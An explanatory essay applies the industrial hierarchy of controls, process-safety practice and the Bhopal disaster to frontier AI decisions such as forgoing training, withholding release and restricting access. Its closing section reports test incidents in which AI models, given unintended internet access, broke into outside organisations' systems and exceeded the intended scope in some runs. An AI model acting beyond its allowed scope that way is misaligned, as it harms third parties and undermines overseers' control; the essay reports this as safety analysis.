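# The hierarchy of controls applied to frontier AI: forgoing training, restricting release and setting usage policies

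## The hierarchy of controls and the stages of a frontier model

The hierarchy of controls is a ranking that safety professionals use to choose how to deal with a danger. Removing the danger comes first, and rules and protective equipment come last. The ranking comes from workplace health, and versions of it now appear in product safety standards and military engineering. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, can decline to train a model, keep a finished model to themselves, or release it with rules about what users may do. These choices look like levels in the same ranking, with declining to train as "elimination" and rules for users as "administrative controls". Whether those labels fit depends on what the levels mean and on what already exists when a developer makes each choice.

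### Hazard, risk and control

A hazard is a thing or condition that can cause harm. Risk combines the likelihood of harm from a hazard with the severity of that harm. A drum of toxic solvent in a locked store that nobody enters is still a hazard, but the risk may be very small. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international standards guide that engineers usually call Guide 51, divides the likelihood of harm into three parts: people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the solvent, these would be how many people breathe the vapour and for how long, how often a drum spills, and whether anyone notices in time to leave.

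A control is any measure that removes a hazard or lowers the risk from it. ISO/IEC Guide 51 calls this a "risk reduction measure", while the US Department of Defense's military standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) uses "mitigation measure" for much the same idea. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies Guide 51's concept of risk to AI. It leaves out responses that do not themselves reduce harm, such as accepting a risk or transferring it through insurance, so these are not controls in that usage.

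The definition of a hazard has also shifted over time. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), an earlier edition of the military standard, treats fuel in the wrong place as a hazard, but not the fuel itself. By that reasoning, solvent would be a hazard as vapour in the air but not in a sealed drum, so a good extractor fan might seem to remove the hazard entirely. If the solvent itself counts as the hazard, the fan does not remove it, because the solvent is still in the building.

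### The five levels

Most people first meet the hierarchy in the version from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* has five levels, in order of preference: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. To illustrate all five, suppose a factory makes plastic housings and prints a part number on each with a solvent-based ink. The solvent is toxic, and the people at the printing station breathe its vapour.

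Elimination means removing a hazard at its source. The factory could mould the numbers into the plastic instead of printing them. NIOSH prefers this level because it makes exposure impossible.

Substitution means replacing the source of the hazard with something less hazardous. For example, a factory can keep printing but switch from solvent-based to plant-based ink, a substitution NIOSH uses as its example. Someone has to check the replacement, since it may bring its own risks or react with other substances in the workplace. The *European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition* also warns that a new substance used to replace a carcinogen may face little regulation simply because its health effects are poorly known.

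An engineering control is a physical or technical barrier that works with little or no cooperation from the people involved. Here the factory keeps the solvent ink, encloses the printing station and fits a fan that draws the vapour away. According to NIOSH, the most effective engineering controls are part of the original equipment design and block the hazard before it reaches the worker. They also need minimal action from users, prevent users from interfering with them, and do not make the work harder. A fan that operators can switch off because it is noisy does not meet these criteria.

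An administrative control is a rule, procedure, training or access limit that works only if people follow or enforce it. The factory might rotate staff so that nobody spends a whole day at the printer, or allow only certain employees into the printing room. NIOSH lists training, job rotation, rest breaks, slower line speeds and "limiting access to hazardous areas or machinery" at this level. Restrictions on a model's release also limit access, so a literal reading of the list would put them at this level, one step from the bottom.

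Personal protective equipment is what workers wear to reduce their exposure, in this case respirators and gloves. The solvent is in the air around the worker, so the respirator has to keep the worker from breathing it in. It has to fit, the worker has to keep it on, and someone has to inspect it and replace it when it wears out.

An employer can use several levels at once, and often has to. NIOSH considers protective equipment necessary while other controls are being developed and when they cannot reduce exposure to a safe level. The factory could reasonably hand out respirators this week, install the fan next month and redesign the mould for next year's product.

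### Why the order runs this way

NIOSH bases the order on how much human action each level needs. It says that elimination, substitution and engineering controls work "without significant human interaction", whereas administrative controls and protective equipment demand significant and continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. A part number in the mould protects every shift, even after the safety manager has left the company, whereas a rota can lapse when a supervisor is short of staff. A one-page chart, also titled *Hierarchy of Controls*, gives a quick test for the lower three levels: an engineering control requires a physical change to the workplace, an administrative control requires the worker or employer to do something, and protective equipment requires workers to wear something.

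ISO/IEC Guide 51 argues similarly that protection built into a product's own characteristics is likely to last, while experience has shown that even well-designed guards can fail or people get around them, and users may not follow the information they receive. NIOSH draws its main dividing line below engineering controls. Guide 51 adds a second line above them, between a design that contains less danger and a barrier around the danger.

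A control can lose much of its protection when it depends on its users. *Preventing Illness and Injury in the Workplace* (1985), a study for Congress by the US Office of Technology Assessment, includes an estimate that hearing protectors in real workplaces achieve on average only about one-third of the noise reduction measured in laboratories. The hierarchy's order is still a generalisation. NIOSH bases it on "general effectiveness", so a badly maintained fan may protect workers less than a strict, well-supervised rota.

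The choice of control also depends on timing. NIOSH finds that elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to introduce into an existing process but may be the simplest and cheapest at the design stage. In the factory, adding a number to the mould costs very little while the mould is still a drawing. Once the toolmaker has cut the steel, the same change requires new tooling and a halt in production. NIOSH's *Prevention through Design Process* builds on this point by having designers, managers, safety specialists and workers review a design together and look for "passive" controls, which need little or no human action once in place. The higher levels may cost more at the start, but they tend to cost less to run because nobody has to keep buying filters and retraining staff.

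### Other versions of the ranking

Two other rankings are close relatives of NIOSH's. The table sets their steps side by side, though the rows match only roughly.

| NIOSH | Department of Defense (MIL-STD-882E) | ISO/IEC (Guide 51) |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Eliminate the hazard through choice of design or material | Inherently safe design |
| Substitution | Alter the design to reduce severity or probability | Inherently safe design |
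| Engineering controls | Engineered features or devices | Guards and protective devices |
| No separate level | Warning devices | No separate step |
| Administrative controls | Signage, procedures, training and protective equipment | Information for users |
| Personal protective equipment | Same step as procedures and training | No separate step |

The top rows need the most care because the sources define the first step differently. The military standard's first step includes switching to a material that removes the hazard, so replacing an ink with a harmless one would count as elimination there but as substitution under NIOSH's hierarchy. Guide 51's first step, "inherently safe design", is broader than either because it covers changes that only reduce a risk as well as those that eliminate a hazard. Process-safety engineers use a similar term, "inherently safer design", for removing or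 shrinking a hazard instead of adding protection around it.

The military standard has the strictest test for the word "eliminated". Analysts assign each possible accident a severity category and a probability level, which together determine its risk rating. Under the Department of Defense scheme, an accident is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. Even if such an accident is "improbable", which generally means a chance of less than one in a million, its risk is rated medium. Only the lowest probability level, "eliminated", avoids a risk rating, and analysts may use it only when the hazard is no longer present. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move an accident to that level. The standard also advises against relying on signage, procedures, training and protective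 equipment alone for accidents in the two highest severity categories.

The N.C. Department of Labor's *What is meant by hierarchy of controls?* gives a simpler version with four levels, in which elimination and substitution share the top one.

In *Hierarchies of Hazard Control*, Jensen replaced the single ranked list with three priorities, which are to eliminate the hazard, then use engineering controls, then use administrative methods. These cover nine strategies, which are not ranked within each priority. Jensen moved substitution down into the engineering group because its benefit can range from substantial to minimal. He also put protective equipment level with training and warnings, arguing that these work best together. For example, a sign on the door of a noisy room protects people's hearing only if they also have ear protection within reach, know how to wear it and work under enforced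 rules.

The broad order survives this criticism, with elimination at the top and engineering controls above measures that depend on people's behaviour. The finer distinctions are weaker. Careful authors disagree about whether the fourth and fifth levels should be ordered at all, so it would be hard to conclude much from placing an AI safeguard at one rather than the other.

### Where the ranking came from

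The ranking took shape in industrial hygiene, the profession that deals with dust, fumes and similar exposures at work. The Office of Technology Assessment traced it to a 1938 American standard for protective equipment. A commentary attached to the standard advised that removing a hazard was better than protecting the worker against it, though the standard itself did not impose this order on employers. In granite cutting, for example, extracting the dust was better than letting it fill the air and giving people masks. A 1947 textbook described respirators as a last line of defence. In 1969 the American National Standards Institute made keeping contaminants out of the air the primary objective, "as far as feasible" through engineering, and two years later the new federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), copied the paragraph into its first set of rules. Weapons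 engineers had a comparable list, and the Department of Defense's 1977 edition starts with design for minimum hazard, followed by safety devices, warning devices, and procedures and training. Injury research was another source. Jensen credits the researcher William Haddon with making "prevent creation of the hazard in the first place" the first of his strategies, and treats today's "eliminate the hazard" as a shorter version of it.

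Professional advice firmly places administrative controls low in the modern five-level hierarchy, but the law has not always followed it. The Office of Technology Assessment recorded that OSHA's early rules for noise and air contaminants ranked administrative and engineering controls equally, with only protective equipment below them. OSHA's rules for particular substances required feasible engineering and work-practice controls first. Employers had to use them even if those controls could not meet the legal exposure limit, and could make up the difference with respirators.

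### The stages of a frontier model

These rankings can apply beyond chemicals and machinery. The Department of Defense applies its standard to software as well as hardware, from design through disposal, and ISO/IEC included misuse that a supplier can reasonably foresee. AI is still a new and awkward case. Most risk management standards written specifically for AI predate frontier models and deal with narrower systems, as Ziosi and colleagues point out. To apply the hierarchy, it helps to know how a model is developed and who can use it at each stage.

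A frontier model starts with a decision to spend money. Researchers run small experiments, use the results to estimate how a much larger model would perform, and choose its size, training data and amount of computing power. At this stage the developer may already have the chips and the staff, but the model does not yet exist.

The training run comes next. Over weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips process huge quantities of text and other data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the data well. Further training then enables the model to hold a conversation or carry out long tasks. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way, so a capable and usable model can exist some time before the run is over.

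Training produces a set of files containing the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of these files and suitable hardware, including someone who stole them, can use the model without further training. Copying the weights costs almost nothing compared with producing them.

Internal use often begins as soon as training ends, or earlier with a checkpoint. Staff test the model, write software with it and use it on the company's own systems, perhaps for months before the public hears of it. The model can already cause harm at this stage, for example if it damages those systems or an employee misuses it.

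With limited access, the developer lets selected outsiders, such as specialist testers, government bodies or a few customers, use the model. They usually send requests over the internet to computers the developer controls, so the weights stay with the developer. General release opens the same kind of service to the public. The developer normally publishes a usage policy, its written rules on what users may do, and adds technical safeguards such as programs that screen requests. After release, it can still tighten the safeguards, close an account or withdraw the model.

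Publishing the weights removes most of those options. Anyone can download the files, run them on private hardware, alter the model with further training and pass it on. The developer can attach a licence, but it has no reliable way to see what people do with their copies or get them back.

| Stage | Who can run the model | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to train | Nobody | Whether to forgo the run, or train a smaller or narrower model |
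| Training run | The developer, from checkpoints | Whether to pause or stop; what data to leave out |
| Stored weights | Anyone with a copy and the hardware | How to guard the files; whether to delete them |
| Internal use | The developer's staff and automated systems | Whether to use the model, and for which tasks |
| Limited access | Selected outsiders, through the developer's service | Whom to admit; which rules and safeguards to apply |
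| General release | The public, through the developer's service | Whether to release; which rules and safeguards to apply |
| Published weights | Anyone with the hardware | Whether to publish; what licence to attach |

Not every model goes through all seven stages. Some never leave internal use, and some developers publish the weights on the day they announce the model. The order is still a useful guide to when each control can apply. A developer can forgo a training run only at the first stage, before training starts. Release restrictions apply after the weights exist, and a usage policy for outside users applies only once limited access begins.

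Ziosi and colleagues group the mitigations for frontier AI by whether they act on the data, the model, the surrounding system or the wider ecosystem. These groups fit the stages fairly well, but they are not ranked by dependability. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data and screening users' requests may serve the same purpose, but they differ a good deal in how much ongoing attention they need.

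A rule in the military standard also applies well to these stages. Before a programme exposes people to a known hazard, the Department of Defense requires a designated authority to formally accept the risk, and one system may need several such acceptances during its life. Each stage from internal use onwards exposes more people to the model, or exposes them in a new way, so a decision that the risk was acceptable for a few hundred staff does not cover the public.

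## How process safety ranks controls, and the evidence for the ranking

The solvent in the printing example harms people who work beside it, but a large chemical plant can hold enough toxic or flammable material to kill people living nearby in a single accident. Process safety, the branch of engineering that tries to prevent such accidents, has its own version of the hierarchy and a method for putting numbers on individual safeguards. This version is probably a closer model for frontier AI than the workplace one, because frontier AI raises a similar worry about rare accidents that harm people outside the company.

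### What a plant does not have cannot leak

In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people and injured 36. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), the disaster inspired the 1977 lecture "What you don't have, can't leak" by Trevor Kletz, a senior safety adviser at Imperial Chemical Industries. *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), a National Research Council study of a pesticide plant in West Virginia, describes the lecture as the first full statement of what engineers now call inherently safer design.

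Designers at the time usually took a plant's stock of dangerous material as given, then added valves, alarms and procedures to control it. Kletz asked whether the plant needed so much of the material, and whether a less dangerous one would do. He also questioned the high temperatures and pressures at which many processes ran.

Kletz did not want to ban plants with large stocks. Dennis Hendershot, a process-safety engineer writing in CEP (2012), the institute's magazine, quotes Kletz accepting that alternative processes would take time to develop and might often prove impossible. Kletz was sure that good design and operation could keep a large stock under control where a plant really needed one. He asked designers only to make a low stock one of their aims, because until then they had given its size "no conscious thought".

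The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), which the institute set up after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, sorts the methods that grew out of the lecture into four strategies:

- Minimise: keep as little of the dangerous material as the process allows, and use smaller equipment where temperature or pressure is high.
- Substitute: use a less dangerous material or a different chemical route, such as water in place of a flammable solvent.
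- Moderate: keep the material, but in a less dangerous form or under milder conditions. NSPE, the US National Society of Professional Engineers, gives the example of ammonia diluted with water to 19%, which will not boil off into a large cloud if its tank fails.
- Simplify: leave out unnecessary complexity, so that operators make fewer mistakes and the plant tolerates the ones they do make.

Some examples of inherently safer design are much older than the lecture. Alfred Nobel invented dynamite in 1867 by soaking nitroglycerine into an inert material, which made it safer to handle, and AIChE counts this as one.

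The same thinking applies to small tasks. In Safety+Health's *The Hierarchy of Controls*, Hendershot discusses a chemical splash that hits a plant operator taking a sample. The investigation looks at training, protective equipment and the layout of the sampling station. Hendershot would first ask whether anyone needs the sample, and then whether the operator could take it from a part of the plant where the chemical is weaker.

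Some hazards cannot be removed without making the product useless. Petrol is useful because it burns, so a refinery cannot make a non-flammable version, though it can hold less petrol at any one time. Jensen (2007) makes the same point about saw blades and dynamite in *Risk Reduction Strategies*.

### Removing a hazard and making it smaller

Inherently safer design can either eliminate a hazard or only reduce it. If a plant replaces its flammable solvent with water, it can no longer have a solvent fire. If it instead halves its stock of solvent, a smaller fire is still possible, so it still needs sprinklers and an evacuation plan.

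Process-safety engineers put both changes in the same top tier, but Jensen separates them. His first strategy, "eliminate the hazard", covers removing a hazard or never creating it. For example, replacing railway tank cars that workers fill from the top with cars they fill from below means nobody has to climb up and risk a fall. His second strategy, "moderate the hazard", covers any change that leaves a weaker hazard in place. Jensen's division is better for deciding whether a change counts as "elimination", since CCPS itself warns that an "inherently safer" process is not "inherently safe".

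The National Research Council points out that every kind of control can make the worst accident less likely, but only reducing the amount of hazardous material also limits how bad that accident can be. If a site holds one ton of a toxic liquid, it cannot release two, even if valves break and operators are absent.

The claim also applies to one hazard at a time, so engineers have to name the hazard before they can call a design inherently safer. They then have to check how the change affects other hazards.

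### Inherent, passive, active and procedural controls

Process safety has three tiers below the inherent one, ordered mainly by what has to happen for a control to work. The table uses the National Research Council's examples, most of which concern a solvent. The last column is only a rough match.

| Tier | Example | What has to happen for it to work | Closest NIOSH level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Water replaces a flammable solvent | Nothing; the fire hazard has gone | Elimination or substitution |
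| Passive | A wall around a storage tank holds any spill | Nothing moves, but the wall must be sound | Engineering controls |
| Active | A control system stops the flow before a vessel overflows | A device must detect the problem and respond | Engineering controls |
| Procedural | An operator watches the level and shuts off the feed | A person must notice, decide and act in time | Administrative controls |

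The split between passive and active controls is the main addition to the five-level hierarchy. NIOSH would call both the wall and the automatic cut-off engineering controls. Unlike the wall, which only has to be standing, the cut-off needs power, a working sensor and a valve that still closes after years of disuse. The National Research Council judges inherent and passive controls to be generally the most robust and reliable, although a plant will usually need all four kinds.

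The boundaries between categories are not sharp. Some would call a reactor inherently safer if it is strong enough to contain a runaway chemical reaction, while others would call it passive because the high pressure still occurs inside. Hendershot thinks the argument is unimportant as long as the design is good. That is sensible for someone choosing a reactor, but the label matters more when a company uses it to claim that it has dealt with a hazard completely.

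### The methyl isocyanate at Bhopal

The worst failure of controls in the chemical industry happened at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, owned by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary. The factory used methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic and volatile liquid, as an intermediate in making its products, and kept a large quantity of it in tanks. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into one of the tanks and began to react with the MIC, giving off heat.

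The plant had several safeguards for this situation, and the National Research Council describes what happened to each:

- Refrigeration should have kept the liquid cold and slowed the reaction. The plant had moved the refrigeration to another area.
- A scrubber should have neutralised escaping vapour. It was not in operation, though it may have dealt with a little of the gas.
- A flare tower should have burned off the rest. It was out of service for maintenance because of a corroded pipe.
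- A water curtain should have reacted with any gas that got out. Its designers had not planned for a release of this size, and it too had corroded.

Shortly after midnight a safety valve opened and released more than 40 tons of the gas into the surrounding neighbourhood. Close to 3,800 residents reportedly died at once. The highest estimates are that 100,000 to 200,000 people later suffered serious illness, disability or early death.

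All four safeguards on this list were active, and all depended on maintenance. The National Research Council traces their failure to how the company managed the plant, including staff cuts, high turnover and a poor response to problems inspectors had found. The failures were not independent, because the same managers neglected all four safeguards. If they had been independent, and each safeguard had been out of order one day in ten, all four would have been out together on only one day in 10,000.

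An inherently safer plant would have depended less on the safeguards. MIC was only an intermediate at the factory. According to an account of Kletz's work in Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, the factory could have used MIC as it was made, and the worst leak would then have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe. Within a year of the disaster, many companies had reduced or eliminated their stocks of hazardous intermediates. In 1985, DuPont began making MIC in Texas without storing any.

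Even that would have reduced the hazard without eliminating it, because a few kilograms of MIC in a pipe can still injure the people next to it. To eliminate the hazard, the factory would have had to make its pesticides without MIC or stop making them.

### Layer-of-protection analysis

Engineers can use the ranking to decide which kind of control to look for first, but not to judge whether a plant has enough controls. For that, they often use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), which estimates how often an accident will get past every safeguard against it. CCPS and several companies developed LOPA in the 1990s. *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026), by two of its originators, dates the method's general use to the publication of a textbook in 2001.

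A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop an accident sequence even if the other safeguards have failed. The analysis runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose one accident with one outcome, such as a reactor that bursts from excess pressure.
2. List the events that could start it and estimate how often each occurs in a year.
3. Allow for anything else the accident needs, such as a source of ignition.
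4. Decide which safeguards count as protection layers, and estimate how often each one fails when the plant needs it.
5. Multiply the frequency of each start event by these probabilities, and add up the results.
6. Compare the total with the highest frequency the company is prepared to accept. If the total is too high, add or improve a layer and repeat the calculation.

The fourth step is the hardest to do honestly, since almost any plant can list many things it does for safety. According to teaching material from Purdue University, a safeguard must pass four tests to earn credit. It must be specific, meaning it can stop this particular accident. A relief valve too small for the expected surge in pressure would fail this test. The safeguard must also be independent of both the event that starts the accident and the other layers. It must be dependable, and engineers usually want it to work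 at least nine times in ten. It must be auditable, so that someone can check periodically that it still works.

CCPS has a longer list, which the consultancy Primatech sets out. Two of the additions are access security, which prevents unauthorized changes to a safeguard, and management of change, which requires a review of any plant alteration that might weaken a safeguard. Bhopal's refrigeration would have failed on management of change.

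#### A worked example

Suppose that the cooling on a reactor fails about once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year, and the pressure starts to rise. A relief valve should open, but it fails 1 time in 100. An alarm also sounds in the control room, where an operator should shut off the feed, and the operator fails 1 time in 10. Either response is enough to prevent the accident, so the reactor bursts only if both fail:

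0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 accidents a year

That is one accident in 10,000 years on average. If the company will accept at most one in 100,000 years, it needs another layer that fails at most 1 time in 10.

In the same example, there would be one accident every 1,000 years without the operator and one every 100 years without the valve. The valve therefore reduces the accident rate by a factor ten times as large as the operator does.

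Whether a safeguard is independent of the failure it guards against can change the estimate just as much. If the faulty cooling system also runs the alarm, the operator may get no warning when the cooling fails. The analyst would then have to give the operator no credit, and the estimate would go back to one accident in 1,000 years.

Inherently safer design affects a different part of the calculation. If engineers choose a chemical reaction that cannot build up dangerous pressure, they can leave pressure explosions out of the analysis. If they use a smaller reactor instead, the cooling may fail just as often, but an explosion will do less damage, so the company might reasonably accept a higher frequency of explosions.

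#### How much credit procedures earn

Procedures usually get little credit, and often none. Purdue's material gives no credit for training or preventive maintenance as separate layers. Both help keep other safeguards working, and the failure rates used for those safeguards already include the effect of training and maintenance.

An operator's response to an alarm can count only under strict conditions. There must be an actual alarm, not just a reading on a screen. Someone trained in the response procedure must always be present to hear it, and must have about 20 minutes to act before conditions become hazardous. Even then, the analyst normally assumes that the response fails 1 time in 10 and counts the operator only once.

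In *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, Chambers (2020) works through a larger case based on the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, which happened after a petrol tank was overfilled. Chambers works for the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, but the figures are illustrative and the regulator does not endorse them. The site in the example fills a tank 50 times a year, and staff connect the wrong tank 1 time in 200, or once every four years.

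Three layers can keep such a mistake from causing a spill. An alarm alerts the control room operator, a second operator checks the level separately, and an automatic trip stops the flow. Each fails 1 time in 10. Chambers can count two human layers because different people measure the level in different ways, and the second operator must also be able to stop the filling. Another possible start event is a faulty level gauge, in which case the alarm doesn't count as a layer because it relies on the same gauge.

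Chambers shows that considering only the worst single start event can understate how much a site needs to cut its risk. By that method, the site would appear to need to cut its risk by a further factor of about 60. Adding together all five start events raises the factor to about 220.

### The evidence that higher levels work better

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence on whether workplaces that rely on the higher levels have fewer accidents, which failure rates for individual devices do not show. It is a systematic review of 100 studies covering 120 attempts to reduce accidents.

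Sixteen of the studies were randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the safety measure. Another 30 compared groups with and without the measure, before and after its introduction. The other 54 measured outcomes repeatedly, often without a comparison group. Dyreborg and colleagues rated about a third of the studies as high quality, a quarter as moderate and the rest as low. The review covers nearly 32 million people, but two national measures account for all except about 305,000 of them.

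Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches did. They worked best when they did not depend on what the reviewers call a "decision-to-use" at the workplace, which fits NIOSH's reason for the ranking. For example, a guard that comes fixed to a machine protects more people than one a supervisor has to order and fit. Coaching and safety training were less effective, and physical training programmes had no detectable effect on accidents. Combined programmes had moderate to strong effects, particularly when they included engineering controls.

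Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that their results agree with the hierarchy, but this agreement does not prove every step in it.

 

Because the review counts elimination and substitution as types of engineering control, it cannot show that removing a hazard works better than putting a barrier around it. It does support ranking all three above training and rules. Dyreborg and colleagues also found too little research on administrative controls, safety campaigns and some kinds of training to be confident about their effects.

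The comparison between levels may also be unfair to training. Engineering controls usually deal with a specific hazard, such as an exposed blade, while the less effective behavioural programmes often tried to prevent every kind of injury at once. Some of the difference could therefore come from how well each programme was targeted. The reviewers also could not check for publication bias, and their search for studies ended in July 2015.

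The review is also limited to accidents at work, so it doesn't cover occupational diseases or disasters like Bhopal. Catastrophes are too rare to measure in a trial, so the case for ranking controls this way in process safety relies more on engineering reasoning and component failure rates.

Those failure rates give some reason to doubt a fixed order. A table from the LOPA textbook, which AIChE has republished with corrections, uses 1 in 100 as the failure rate for a relief valve, but the published and industry figures behind it range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. A valve with a failure rate of 1 in 10 is no more reliable than the operator in the worked example. In Chambers's fuel depot, the automatic trip gets the same credit as each human check because it does not meet the relevant engineering standard. The order is a good guide to where to look first, but a measured failure rate for a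 particular safeguard should count for more than its tier.

The number of injuries a control prevents also depends on how many people it covers. Dyreborg and colleagues found that regulation and enforcement had fairly small effects, but noted that they can prevent a lot of injuries because they apply to so many people. For example, if one worker in 100 is injured each year, a machine guard that prevents half of the injuries among 10,000 workers would avoid 50 a year. A rule that prevents 5% of injuries among a million workers would avoid 500, even though it protects each worker less than the guard does.

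### When a safer plant moves the risk elsewhere

The main objection to inherently safer design is that it can make one site safer by putting other people in danger. The National Research Council gives the example of a plant that replaces a large storage tank with a smaller one. The new tank is too small to take a delivery from a railway tank car, so the chemical comes by road instead. A rail car holds roughly ten times as much as a lorry, so if the plant uses as much of the chemical as before, about ten lorry journeys replace each rail delivery.

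The people living beside the plant are safer, since the largest possible leak there is smaller, but people along the road now face a new risk. A spill on the road could also be harder to deal with. The plant has gas detectors and staff who know the chemical well, whereas a public emergency crew may have to handle any of hundreds of substances in an unpredictable place. Depending on the route, the total risk could go up.

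The usual reply is to count the risk across the whole operation, including transport, before calling a change safer. The smaller tank can still be safer overall if the plant finds a safer delivery route, or if deliveries add less risk than the large tank did. The objection is also much weaker if the plant needs less of the chemical in total, or makes it on site and uses it immediately. The National Research Council describes a plant in Texas where the next stage of the process consumes MIC moments after it forms, so the plant needs neither the storage tank nor the deliveries.

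I find this reply convincing for chemical plants, where one company can usually see

 both ends of the delivery route and add up the risks. The sum is harder when the risk moves to a different company, as it may when one AI developer holds back and others do not.

Comparing all the effects of each option will not always show which is best. The West Virginia plant, which Bayer later owned, was the only site in the United States that stored large quantities of methyl isocyanate (MIC). In 2008 an explosion there killed two employees and threw debris against the shield around an MIC tank, but the tank survived. The National Research Council then compared the options Bayer had considered, including making the pesticide without MIC, using MIC as soon as it formed, and storing less of it.

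None of the options was best on every count. Immediate use would have removed the risk of a catastrophic release into the community, but it required a major redesign and gave a less pure product. Bayer's existing process put neighbours at greater risk from stored MIC, but it produced much less wastewater, which reduced the danger to local rivers and streams. Residents, employees and owners could reasonably weigh those risks differently. The National Research Council recommended making such judgements explicit, because existing scoring systems for inherent safety tend to hide them in a single number.

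## Stating the hazard before ranking the controls

People who argue about frontier AI often have different dangers in mind, and the same decision can rank very high or very low in the hierarchy depending on which danger they mean. At Bayer's plant in West Virginia, people could disagree about the options, but they were all considering the same hazard, a tank of methyl isocyanate.

A control's level in the hierarchy depends on which hazard it is meant to address. In the printing example, changing to plant-based ink is substitution if the hazard is solvent vapour, but it is not a control if the hazard is rollers that can trap an operator's fingers. Similarly, suppose a company trains a model that is very good at breaking into computers and decides to keep it in-house. The decision removes the hazard of criminals using the model through the company's public service, but not the hazard of a thief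 copying the weights, which are still on the company's servers.

### Five candidate hazards

People use "the danger" of a frontier model to mean at least five different things:

- **A model that acts harmfully during training.** Developers now train models partly by having them carry out tasks on computers. A half-trained model may therefore be able to run programs and, if its isolation fails, reach other people's systems.
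- **Weights that someone can steal or misuse inside the company.** A thief needs a copy of the files, but an employee may only need a login. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the developer's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, notes that internal tools can be less restricted than public products.
- **A particular dangerous capability.** One example in the policy is the ability to give people with a basic technical background significant help in making and using chemical or biological weapons.
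- **Public access to that capability.** Here the worry is that anyone with an account can use it.
- **The existence of such a model anywhere.** This covers every developer in every country, including those that have not started training yet.

The table compares three decisions a company might make: forgoing training, withholding release and using the model only internally, and restricting access. Restricting access means letting only selected outsiders use the model, or giving the public a version with some capabilities withheld. For example, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first.

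| Hazard | Forgoing training | Withholding release | Restricting access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model acting harmfully during training | Removes it | No effect, since training is over | No effect, since training is over |
| Weights open to theft or misuse inside the company | Removes it | Does not remove it | Does not remove it |
| A dangerous capability | Removes it, unless an older model already has it | Reduces exposure, but staff can still use it | Reduces exposure, but staff and chosen outsiders can still use it |
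| Public access to the capability | Removes it | Removes it while the company holds back and the weights stay secure | Reduces exposure, by an amount that depends on who gets in |
| Such a model existing anywhere | Does not remove it if another developer has one or trains one | Does not remove it, but fewer people can use this one | Does not remove it, but fewer people can use this one |

Forgoing training removes four of these hazards, at least for the company's own new model. Withholding release removes only public access, and restricting access removes none. A company that wants credit for keeping a model in-house therefore has a reason to define the hazard as public access, while a critic who thinks only a worldwide halt is enough has a reason to define it as the model existing anywhere.

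Public access is a doubtful choice of hazard because ISO/IEC Guide 51 treats people's exposure to a hazard as part of the risk, and public access to a capability looks a lot like exposure. The same problem arose in the 1977 military standard, which counted fuel as a hazard only when it was in the wrong place. A hazard can be a condition as well as a thing, so the choice is not wrong by definition. But if public access is the hazard, a company can claim to have removed it while the capability is still on its servers.

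One way to test such a claim is to ask what the company still has to guard. If the unreleased model needs locked servers and checks on staff, something dangerous remains.

### Evidence that danger can come before release

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

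On 2 December, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two federal cybersecurity offices had already given a similar assessment. They confirmed that the discoveries affected some cryptography in current use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA still urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Earlier findings had been less worrying. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of a common cipher, neither of which affected systems in use.

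The December announcement involves several hazards, and the companies are using different controls for them. The old cryptography is weak, so both companies are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. An attacker could use the written findings, so the companies have restricted access to them and are not publishing their methods. The models might find more weaknesses or help someone exploit them, so the companies have tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to both their internal and commercial models, which suggests that they think the danger begins before release.

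Forgoing training would have removed these models' ability to find the weaknesses, but the weaknesses would still exist. The companies argue that early discovery gives defenders time to act, which is a real benefit of training and testing the models. Their announcement is evidence of a hazard before release, but it does not report that anyone has been harmed.

Several other tests did affect outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each time, the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the open internet. One of the four incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

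The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar problem with Claude Mythos 5. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's models also inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

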